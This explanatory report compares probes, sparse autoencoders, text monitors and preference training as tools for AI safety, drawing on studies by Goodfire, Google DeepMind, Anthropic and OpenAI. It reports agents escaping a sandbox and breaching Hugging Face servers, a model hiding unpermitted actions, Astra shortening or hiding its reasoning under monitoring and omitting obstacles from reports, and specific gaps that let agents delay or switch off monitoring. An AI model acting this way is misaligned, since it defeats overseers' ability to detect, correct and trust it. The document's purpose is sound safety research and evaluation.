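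According to Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, earlier work on such methods relied mostly on small, synthetic datasets in which researchers had planted a misleading pattern. The methods worked on those datasets, but a model learns many things at once from a developer's data, so the team tried related methods on Dolci, the public dataset used to post-train the OLMo 3 models.

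They first planted traits they had chosen in 5% of the data, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. The resulting model mentioned goblins in half of its answers to a set of benchmark questions. Steering the model towards the unwanted trait during training, as in preventative steering, substantially reduced how much of the trait it learned.

The method worked less well on a problem that was already in the data. Preference training on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the researchers wanted to strengthen refusal. Steering on the preferred answers had a weak effect, and the trained model also responded less to the refusal direction. Recomputing the direction from the trained model restored only part of its effect. Training had apparently circumvented the steering and damaged the refusal direction as a tool, much as training against a frozen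 probe damages the probe. Steering on the rejected answers worked better. Some of those answers were refusals, and because steering already supplied the refusal direction, training put less pressure on the model to move away from refusing.

### Finding out what preference data will teach

A preference dataset records which of two answers is better but not why. If the preferred answers contain more bold text, a model may learn to use more of it. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for such patterns before DPO. They worked with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained to imitate good answers.

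Their audit has five steps:

1. Run the autoencoder on both answers in every pair and record which features are active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious texts.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, without regard to which answer won.
4. For each concept and each group of pairs, measure how much more often the concept's features appear in preferred answers than in rejected ones.
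5. Compare that figure with the rest of the dataset, and keep only differences that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

If $u_{i,m}$ is the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in pair $i$ for concept $m$, and $B_k$ is a group of pairs, the score is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

The subtraction matters because preferred answers may be longer on average and so activate more features of every kind. Suppose a concept appears in preferred answers 10 percentage points more often than in rejected ones within a group, and 8 points more often elsewhere. Then 8 of the 10 points reflect a general pattern, and only 2 are particular to the group. Another language model writes a description of each group, and a person can look through the examples it is based on.

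The researchers then ran DPO and compared the model's answers before and after. Across concepts, the predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). In a second version of the audit, the researchers looked for lessons tied to particular kinds of prompt, and the predictions accounted for 58% of the variation. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, too little to have much visible effect. These figures probably overstate how well the audit would predict behaviour elsewhere, because the test prompts came from Dolci too and the same autoencoder measured both the predictions and the outcomes.

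The specific findings are more convincing. The audit found groups of pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, and on separate safety benchmarks the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after DPO. The audit also found pairs that rewarded flattering users who had speculative physics theories, and others that rewarded adding web links to answers on sensitive subjects. After training, the model did more of both, and nearly all the links were invented.

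Once developers know about an unwanted lesson, they can delete the pairs or tokens that teach it, or use reward shaping, which subtracts the concept's score, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the reward, as in the number puzzle. Suppose that the data in effect give the model a reward of 0.2 for complying with a harmful request, and that compliance has a concept score of 1. Setting $\lambda = 0.2$ cancels that reward, which deleting pairs can also do. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ creates a penalty of 0.3 each time the model complies, which deleting pairs can't do, so the model learns to refuse more than it did before DPO.

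The experiments supported this. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also making the models refuse harmless ones. The models kept much of the general ability they had gained from DPO, although larger penalties eventually reduced it.

The method worked less well on narrow behaviours. The researchers tried to suppress four that were tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Deleting the pairs that taught one kind of objectionable fan fiction didn't stop DPO from encouraging it, perhaps because the model had already learned it from a larger set of examples earlier in post-training. Targeting one element of formatting often reduced others too. Autoencoder features were more precise than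 probes but removed less of the formatting overall.

The audit and preference training clearly meet the test for economic complements. Knowing what a dataset would teach can prevent harm only if there is a training run. Here, that knowledge let the researchers keep much of the benefit of DPO while avoiding a loss of safety that came with it. The audit also makes DPO more valuable, because a developer no longer has to accept the unwanted lesson to get the wanted ones. A language model that only read the preference pairs might provide some of the same benefit, so the result doesn't prove that an audit has to use a model's internals.

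### Where the line between shaping and detecting holds

The linear probe in AxBench and the failed correction of hallucinations support the objection's division of labour. In both cases, a direction carried useful information about the model's behaviour but gave a developer little or no control over it. That limit doesn't apply to internals-based tools in general. ReFT-r1 learned a single direction that detected concepts about as well as the probe and steered more than five times as well, because its training rewarded both detection and steering.

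Preference-trained vectors are the hardest to classify as either preference optimisation or interpretability, because they are produced by preference optimisation and used for steering. If developers adopted them widely by 2028, both sides of the original forecast could claim to be right. CAFT and preventative steering also shape behaviour through a model's internals, but they still need training data that contains what the model should learn. The audit of Dolci does more than report on a finished model, but it depends on training even more than those two methods do, so it supports the conclusion that neither family of methods can replace the other.

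## Comparisons of probes with monitors that read text

A text monitor is a closer substitute for a probe than preference training is. If a developer had to switch off its probes, it could replace them with a text monitor the same day. More preference training would take time and might not help, because the requests the probes were there to catch are the ones the trained model still answers.

Researchers who test probes as detectors compare them with other detectors. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, mention training a model to refuse harmful requests only to say that current methods aren't robust enough. They compare their probes with language models that read the same prompts.

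### Detecting requests for cyberattacks

The probes and text monitors had to decide, from the prompt alone, whether a user was asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because legitimate requests look so similar. A student may ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and a programmer may want a piece of code checked for vulnerabilities. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through the model, and the researchers trained them on about 3,200 prompts, none of them very long. The text monitors were three Gemini 2.5 models (Pro, Flash and the smaller Flash Lite) instructed to classify the prompt. The researchers tried eight other instructions, but none was clearly better.

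The simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 14% in short prompts, because it averages its score over all the tokens. If each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, the request on its own has an average score of 5. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, about the average length of the harmless long prompts in the test, the average falls to −0.999, almost the same as for ordinary code alone. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts.

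Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one ordinary token in a million gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. One design that used the maximum caught every long attack but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two ideas. It averages over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest of those averages:

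$$f(S) = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the weight the probe has learned to give it. A single stray token is now less likely to trigger the probe, but a short harmful passage still can. This probe missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and independently arrived at some that use the maximum. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

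| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (text) | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
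| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (text) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The "rewritten attacks" are harmful requests that another language model had put into a new form. The overall error in the last column is a weighted average, which works out as

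$$E = \frac{50a + 2h + 5m}{57}$$

where $a$ is the average rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts, $h$ the rate on harmless questions about security, and $m$ the average share of attacks missed across five kinds of attack. The heavy weight on $a$ reflects how rare real attacks are. For Flash, $a$ is about 0.5%, $h$ about 16.9% and $m$ about 11.5%, which gives 2.04%.

By this measure Flash did better than every probe, although Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their probe outperforms all the language models. Under an earlier weighting, which counted a missed attack one-fifth as heavily, the selected probe had a lower error than Flash, at 0.88% against 1.32%. The ranking therefore depends on how a developer weighs a missed attack against a false alarm. The margins of error are also wide, so the safest reading is that the best probes and the two larger Gemini models are about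 equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash but about twice as many rewritten ones.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

### Passing the uncertain cases to a language model

A developer doesn't have to choose one detector for every prompt. In a cascade, the probe accepts its own verdict when its score is very low or very high, and a language model decides the cases in between. If the probe costs $c_p$ per prompt, the language model costs $c_L$, and the probe passes on a share $s$ of prompts, the average cost is

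$$C = c_p + s\,c_L$$

The next table sets the cost of having Flash read every prompt at 1 and the cost of the probe at 0.0001. It assumes that all prompts cost the same to read.

| Share passed to Flash | Cost per prompt | Compared with Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 1/10,000 |
| 2% | 0.0201 | about 1/50 |
| 3% | 0.0301 | about 1/33 |
| 8% | 0.0801 | about 1/12 |
| All | 1.0001 | no saving |

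Kramár and colleagues aren't consistent about which row applies. In one place they report that their most accurate setting passes on 8% of prompts, and in another about 3%. They also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, which would match a share of 2%. The share of prompts can differ from the share of the cost because prompts vary greatly in length, but that doesn't explain the two figures for the same setting.

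On any of these figures, the language model accounts for nearly all of the cost. If the probe were ten times as expensive, the cost of the 8% cascade would rise only from 0.0801 to 0.0810. A developer therefore has little reason to look for a cheaper probe. A more accurate probe would save far more, because it would pass fewer cases to the language model.

The cascade suggests that probes and text monitors can be complements as well as rivals. Suppose a developer has only enough computing for Flash to read 8% of its traffic. If the developer picks those prompts at random, Flash will catch about 7% of all attacks, since it misses roughly one in nine of those it reads. If a probe picks them, the same number of calls to Flash can bring the error on all traffic below what Flash would achieve by reading everything. The probe therefore complements the text monitor when computing is scarce, because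 it makes each call to Flash more useful. A developer with enough computing for Flash to read everything would gain only a little accuracy by adding a probe, so it might treat the two as substitutes and use Flash alone.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic built a similar arrangement in the opposite order, starting with text monitors and then adding probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The system covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

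The previous version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The researchers replaced it with an "exchange classifier", a single language model that judges each answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless on their own. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. That is about half the rate, but both counts are small. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

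To reduce the cost, the researchers had a smaller language model read every exchange and pass about 10% of them to a larger one. The small model cost about a third as much as the large one. If the large model costs 1 per exchange, the small one adds 0.33 for every exchange and the large one adds 0.1 on average, for a total of 0.43. Screening accounts for 77% of that total, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report, and most of the money was spent on exchanges that turned out to be fine.

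A probe can do this screening with almost no additional compute. In the final system, a linear probe reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with a text classifier's output. This system uses about an eighth of the compute of the text-only cascade. Removing the first stage's compute would reduce the total only by a factor of about four, so the second stage must also use less compute per exchange or run less often.

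Anthropic's headline figure, a compute saving of more than 40 times, is relative to the exchange classifier. That classifier used 50% more compute than the previous version, so the saving relative to the previous version is closer to 27 times.

Refusals fell as well. When the researchers ran the new system on production traffic without letting it act on its verdicts, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. That is 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 refusals in a million for the previous version. Some of the 500 will have been real attempts at misuse, so the rate of false refusals should be lower still. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found one strategy that made Claude answer all eight target questions in as much detail as it would without the safeguards. (Experts outside the testing programme did find such strategies against the text-only cascade, with substantial effort and automated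 tools.)

Cunningham and colleagues found that probes were about as robust as small text classifiers on stored jailbreaks, and that combining a probe with a text classifier could be more robust than using either alone. This matters for the argument about rivals because it suggests that the probe detects some attacks the text classifier misses. If both missed the same attacks, a developer would keep the probe only to save money.

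Their probe also averages its scores over a run of neighbouring tokens, as Google's does, so that a single odd token can't cause a whole answer to be flagged. Their labels classified only whole exchanges as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score an answer as Claude writes it, and an answer may begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. They therefore gave more weight in training to the tokens that best revealed the harm, so that the probe could still rate the opening as harmless.

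Both papers describe a developer's tests of its own product. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) is a vendor's account of a monitor for a different problem, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that the company built to detect this signal in real time. If most sessions are innocent, false alarms could outnumber real catches even at a low error rate, so such a probe may be better suited to the first stage of a cascade than to deciding what to block.

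### What Claude recognised without saying so

In the comparisons so far, the text monitor could in principle have found what the probe found, but it would have needed more compute. The case for looking inside a model would be much stronger if its internals contained something important that never appears in its text. Recognition of being tested is a good candidate, because a model that realises it is in a safety test may behave better than it would with real users.

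Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a written description. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven about alignment and nine about capabilities. For each transcript, they generated a description of the activation at each of 50 random tokens from Claude's responses. A language model then checked whether any of the descriptions referred to a test. Another grader searched the transcript itself for places where Claude said it might be in a test.

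The descriptions pointed to a test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never voiced any suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

In the blackmail scenario, the text was the better source, because Claude stated its suspicion of being tested more often than the descriptions revealed it. This is probably because Claude's responses ran to thousands of tokens and the researchers sampled only 50. But even the tokens right next to a stated suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention a test. The method can therefore miss a thought the model has just written down, and it presumably misses some unwritten thoughts too.

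The 5% threshold is also weakly supported. It comes from a comparison with ordinary coding sessions, in which the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, or 4%. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from normal use. The method is also sensitive to small errors, because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If it wrongly identified a test in one description in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts from those errors alone.

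Better evidence comes from experiments that changed how likely Claude was to think it was in a test. When the researchers steered Claude's activations towards that idea, the method found more recognition in all six evaluations they tried, and it found less when they steered away. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The measured recognition fell or stayed the same in every case, but several differences were small enough to be due to chance. The method therefore seems to measure something real. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it isn't calibrated, so a reading of 20% doesn't mean that Claude believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

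Other methods might also have found that Claude recognised it was being tested. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, some descriptions named the benchmark. Any monitor that read the prompt could have named it too, but the descriptions are evidence that Claude had also recognised it. A developer could also ask Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but point out that Claude might work out the answer only when asked, or answer dishonestly. They also think a linear probe might detect the same recognition.

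A probe would certainly use less compute. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so the 50 for one transcript take about 25,000. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million, which is roughly where the researchers think the method stops being practical. An autoencoder of this kind suits occasional audits, and is more an alternative to a human investigator than to a text monitor.

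Its best results came from explaining behaviour that people had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Readers of the text could see the switch but not its cause. The descriptions showed that, long before it answered, Claude was treating Russian as the user's real first language. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

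A more systematic test had a similar result. The researchers had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. Even without access to the model's training data, agents that could read the descriptions could find out why it did this. The descriptions did not help them find significantly more of the odd habits, which an agent can discover by talking to the model. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help agents find the root cause. An agent that could search only the pretraining data did well without looking inside the model, because that data contained the fictional research paper that led to the behaviour.

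In both cases, the text was enough to show that something was wrong, and the model's internals helped explain why. An explanation is most useful to a developer that can use it to repair the training data. The autoencoder therefore complements training better than a probe that only blocks requests, and text monitors are less of a substitute for the autoencoder than for the probe.

### Whether a detector reads the rule

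A detector can be accurate even if it hasn't learned what its developer thinks it has. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) examined this for systems that check a model's output against written rules, such as data protection law. Three of the four researchers had earlier argued in *Interpretability as Alignment* that interpretability should have a larger role, so they had no obvious wish to find fault with probes.

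If a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company has kept it for 400, a good detector should report a violation, but not if a different rule allows the company to keep the data. Sadhu and colleagues deleted, shuffled or swapped the rules and found that the accuracy of every fast detector they tested stayed the same, a fault they call rule blindness. The detectors included their own probe and guard models, which are language models trained to classify text. Some guard models never receive the rule, so they couldn't have used it. Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and correctly identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one.

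They confirmed it with a test that pairs two rules with two scenarios. The data example can be extended to show how this works:

| | Data deleted after 60 days | Data kept for 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Rule: keep for at least a year | Violates | Complies |

Each rule has one violation and so does each scenario, so a detector that reads only the scenario will do no better than guessing, even if 400 days sounds suspicious. In the researchers' version of this test, the fast detectors failed whether they used activations or text. A language model that reasoned step by step before giving a verdict succeeded.

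The probe did only moderately well on unfamiliar material too. The researchers fitted it on ten of the eleven datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a simple model that counts words and ignores their order. But the probe was well ahead on one set of regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) and well behind on questions about law (0.549 against 0.865). The alarm threshold also didn't carry over from one field to another, and a developer that reused it would have had a huge number of false alarms.

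These results come mainly from a probe on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, built with a simple method that needs only about ten labelled pairs from each dataset. Google's probes had far more data and a better design. They also had a fixed target, so they never needed to read a rule. Rule blindness is a bigger problem for a developer whose policies vary between customers or change from month to month.

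In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), the OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing put a description of the monitoring task into the model's prompt and then fitted a probe to the resulting activations. They recommended this method, which they called prompted probing, for developers with computing to spare, because it needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe. But it loses much of the probe's advantage in computing, since the model has to process the text again with the description added. Adding the description also may not be enough, since the failure of Latent Policy Guard shows that a detector can be given the rule and still not use it.

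For changing rules, then, the important difference is whether a detector can reason, and at present the detectors that can work in text. A cascade can use this by having the probe flag general signs of trouble and the language model apply the rule to the flagged cases. However, the cascade misses any violation that the probe doesn't flag. Deleting data after 60 days looks like good practice, so a probe would probably not flag it, and the language model that could have detected the violation would never receive it.

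## What developers deployed from 2024 to late 2026

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, called Golden Gate Claude, for about a day. Anthropic steered it by holding one sparse autoencoder feature, which responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, far above its normal level. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic offered it as a research demonstration, not a safety measure, and no release depended on it. The steering did not change the weights, which Anthropic had trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI.

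This is still the best-known case of a large developer steering a model that anyone could use. Developers have since used internals-based tools mostly to audit new models before release and to monitor models as they run. These uses differ in what they can change. A probe may stop one answer or lead someone to pause a training run without affecting whether the developer releases the model.

### Looking inside Claude before release

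When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said that its safety evaluations included tests based on mechanistic interpretability for the first time. According to the system card, these tests were useful because Sonnet 4.5 often remarked during evaluations that it seemed to be in a test, which made good results hard to trust.

The auditors looked for directions in the activations that represented this suspicion, suppressed them and ran the tests again. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 tests normally and in 6 of 100 with the suspicion suppressed. The second figure may be a better guide to what users will see. But suppression can also damage a model, so auditors have to check that altering random directions doesn't cause the same increase.

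Anthropic used steering to test Sonnet 4.5 but released the model as trained, without steering, and called it its most aligned so far. An alarming enough test result could presumably have delayed the release, but Anthropic set no threshold for one. Its card for the Claude 4 models, published four months earlier, lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits as training methods.

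Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The autoencoders revealed the model's unspoken suspicions that it was being tested and helped trace its unexpected Russian answers to faulty training data. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research summary on LessWrong, describes the autoencoders as a source of hypotheses that other methods have to confirm, and says they are worth using this way in audits before release. A finding like the one about Russian can lead to better training data, but it is much less likely to affect whether the model is released.

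Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early versions of the model occasionally did things they had no permission to do and then hid what they had done. The auditors found that features related to concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes, even where the model's written reasoning left its intent unclear. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners, but the reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could measure from behaviour.

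### Probes on live requests

Misuse probes have a much clearer role in released products. Kramár and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that their findings had informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic described its own probe-based classifiers the same month, although in the published test on production traffic the system didn't act on its classifications. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, an earlier summary in the same series, calls probes "a practical and deployed component" of frontier safety systems, based on the two papers.

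According to the summary, Anthropic's probe reads all of a model's layers, while Google's reads only one. Google's system checks only the prompt, so it can act before Gemini writes anything, but it can't catch a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer. The summary also describes cyberattacks as a harder target than Anthropic's weapons categories. Every method Google tested still let known jailbreaks through more than 1% of the time.

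Each output from such a probe can affect whether one user gets an answer, and probes can also indirectly affect whether a model is released. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter level of protection against weapons misuse under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. Text-based classifiers were a large part of that protection. If a probe takes over some of their work, the release depends partly on the probe, though a developer with enough computing power could go back to using text-based classifiers alone.

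Google continued to use conventional training methods. Its technical report on Gemini 2.5, the model family used in the published probe tests, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (learning to reproduce good answers), reward modelling and reinforcement learning. The probes target misuse by users, and neither company's paper covers a model that misbehaves on its own or learns to evade the probe during reinforcement learning.

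*Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a LessWrong post, credits OpenAI and Anthropic with moving some of this work from research into production. It adds that being able to interpret something inside a model doesn't show that doing so makes anyone safer than a simpler behavioural method would. The misuse probes improve on behavioural methods mainly by costing less to run. OpenAI's more recent monitors are a harder case because they look for misbehaviour by the model itself.

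### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face attack

In March 2026, OpenAI used a text monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking to watch its internal coding agents. The monitor read the agents' tool calls and reasoning after each session had ended and sent suspicious cases to people for review (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

Four months later, agents running on an internal OpenAI research model escaped from an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, reports that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym and coordinated through an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials there. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's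 own research clusters. OpenAI had no monitor for misaligned behaviour running on those evaluations, so the attack provides no evidence about whether probes or text monitors are better at catching such agents.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of AI systems, tried to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring as it had stood before the company expanded it. They found three kinds of gap:

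- About 10% of the traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that should have gone to the monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, because the monitor skipped the points at which an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory.
- The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could postpone its review indefinitely.
- Two settings under the control of the software that called the agent switched off monitoring for new agents.

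A better detector would not have closed any of these gaps, because a probe connected to the traffic in the same way would have missed the same sessions. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses and is still working on one.

In August, OpenAI announced a new system that began with activation classifiers. In the same announcement, it said that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments, and that it was now applying its alignment training across more stages of its most capable runs. It was also improving its reward models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations and less inclined to exploit weak graders. OpenAI thus brought in probes and expanded reward-based training in response to the same event.

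### Four layers, and a way around the first

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, numbers the parts of the system from 0 to 3. Diario TI and NDTV Profit, in *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, describe what each does:

- **Layer 0, activation probes.** These look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms in return.
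- **Layer 1, a model-based reviewer.** A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, its chain of thought and its tool use.
- **Layer 2, an investigative agent.** It reconstructs what happened from the agent's full history and can run code in isolation to check evidence. A security investigator looks for incidents that need a response, and an alignment investigator looks for behaviour worth studying.
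- **Layer 3, automated investigation.** For sensitive work, the system compares the transcript with network logs and other records before it decides whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still testing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. This gives the later stages some chance of finding what the probes miss.

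As protection against a single event, a 5% sample is weak. If a dangerous episode produces $k$ separate pieces of traffic, the probes miss them all, and the system samples each piece independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is

$$P = 1 - 0.95^{k}$$

One piece has a 5% chance of being sampled. The chance that at least one is sampled rises to 51% with 14 pieces and 90% with 45. A long-running agent might well produce that many. If the system sampled whole sessions instead, the chance would stay at 5% however long the agent worked.

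The sample is more useful for measuring how much the probes miss. Suppose a million pieces of traffic go unflagged, and the reviewer sees 50,000 of them and finds five real problems. That suggests about 100 among the million. With so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 230, but OpenAI would at least know the rough scale. The estimate counts only problems the reviewer recognises, so if an agent hides its intentions from both the probes and a reviewer who reads text, the sample will make the probes look better than they are.

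Much of the riskiest traffic never goes through the probes. According to NDTV Profit, frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip Layer 0, the probe stage, because of the probes' sensitivity, and go straight to the reviewer. This makes sense if the probes would flag a large share of that traffic. A screen that passes on 90% of traffic saves at most 10% of the reviewer's work, and the traffic it doesn't pass on might include a real problem. In August, OpenAI required its new monitoring, including the probes, for all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By late October, a text monitor had replaced the probes as the first stage on the runs that OpenAI worried about most.

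The reviewer checks those runs whenever an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an agent could delay review by continuing to work.

### Alarms and the people who answer them

The monitors have led to at least one decision about training. In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment through DNS, the system that looks up websites' numerical addresses. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. If frontier runs skipped the probes by then, the reviewer that reads text would have been the first layer to detect the incident.

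OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face attack with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the real agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI points out that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. The replay was also an easier test than a new attack, since OpenAI had rebuilt the system with this incident in mind. It tested all the layers together, so the alert doesn't show that the probes were needed.

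OpenAI's response to an alert depends on the workload. Only alerts from frontier training can wake a responder at any hour. OpenAI limits most other alerts to working hours and has switched them off for internal Codex traffic, because there are too many false alarms. Some critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would do so if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

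Outside the company, a version of the system monitors tool use by models above OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and warn a business customer's own security team, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. It covers one of OpenAI's programming interfaces but not an older one, so whether tool use is monitored can depend on which interface a customer's software uses.

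OpenAI does not use these alarms as a training signal. When a training sample sets off a monitor, the company keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, so the model has no incentive to hide what it did. OpenAI discourages misconduct separately, with better reward models. This is close to the division of labour in the complementarity objection, although the check kept out of training is mostly a language model reading text.

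### Astra's control over its own reasoning

A monitor that reads the chain of thought depends on the model to write down what it is doing. OpenAI tested how well models can control their written reasoning by telling them to change it in a particular way and checking whether they did. A simple instruction might be to leave out a certain word. OpenAI wants models to be bad at following such instructions, because a model that can't edit its reasoning on request probably can't clean it up for a monitor either.

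Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, reports the results from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The test used more than 13,000 tasks, and these figures are for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Followed the instruction to change its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI also found some signs that Astra does hide its reasoning, in addition to being able to. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote a much shorter one. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. When researchers explicitly told Astra to evade monitoring, its monitorability fell further.

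The next version OpenAI released, GPT-6.2 Astra, continued the trend. Its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, says that it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations.

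A fall in monitorability makes apparent safety improvements harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80% of these cases, they would raise 80 flags. Forty flags for Astra could then mean that it misbehaved 50 times with the same detection rate, or 100 times with half that rate. The monitors also judge actions, which are harder to hide than thoughts, so some of the improvement is probably real.

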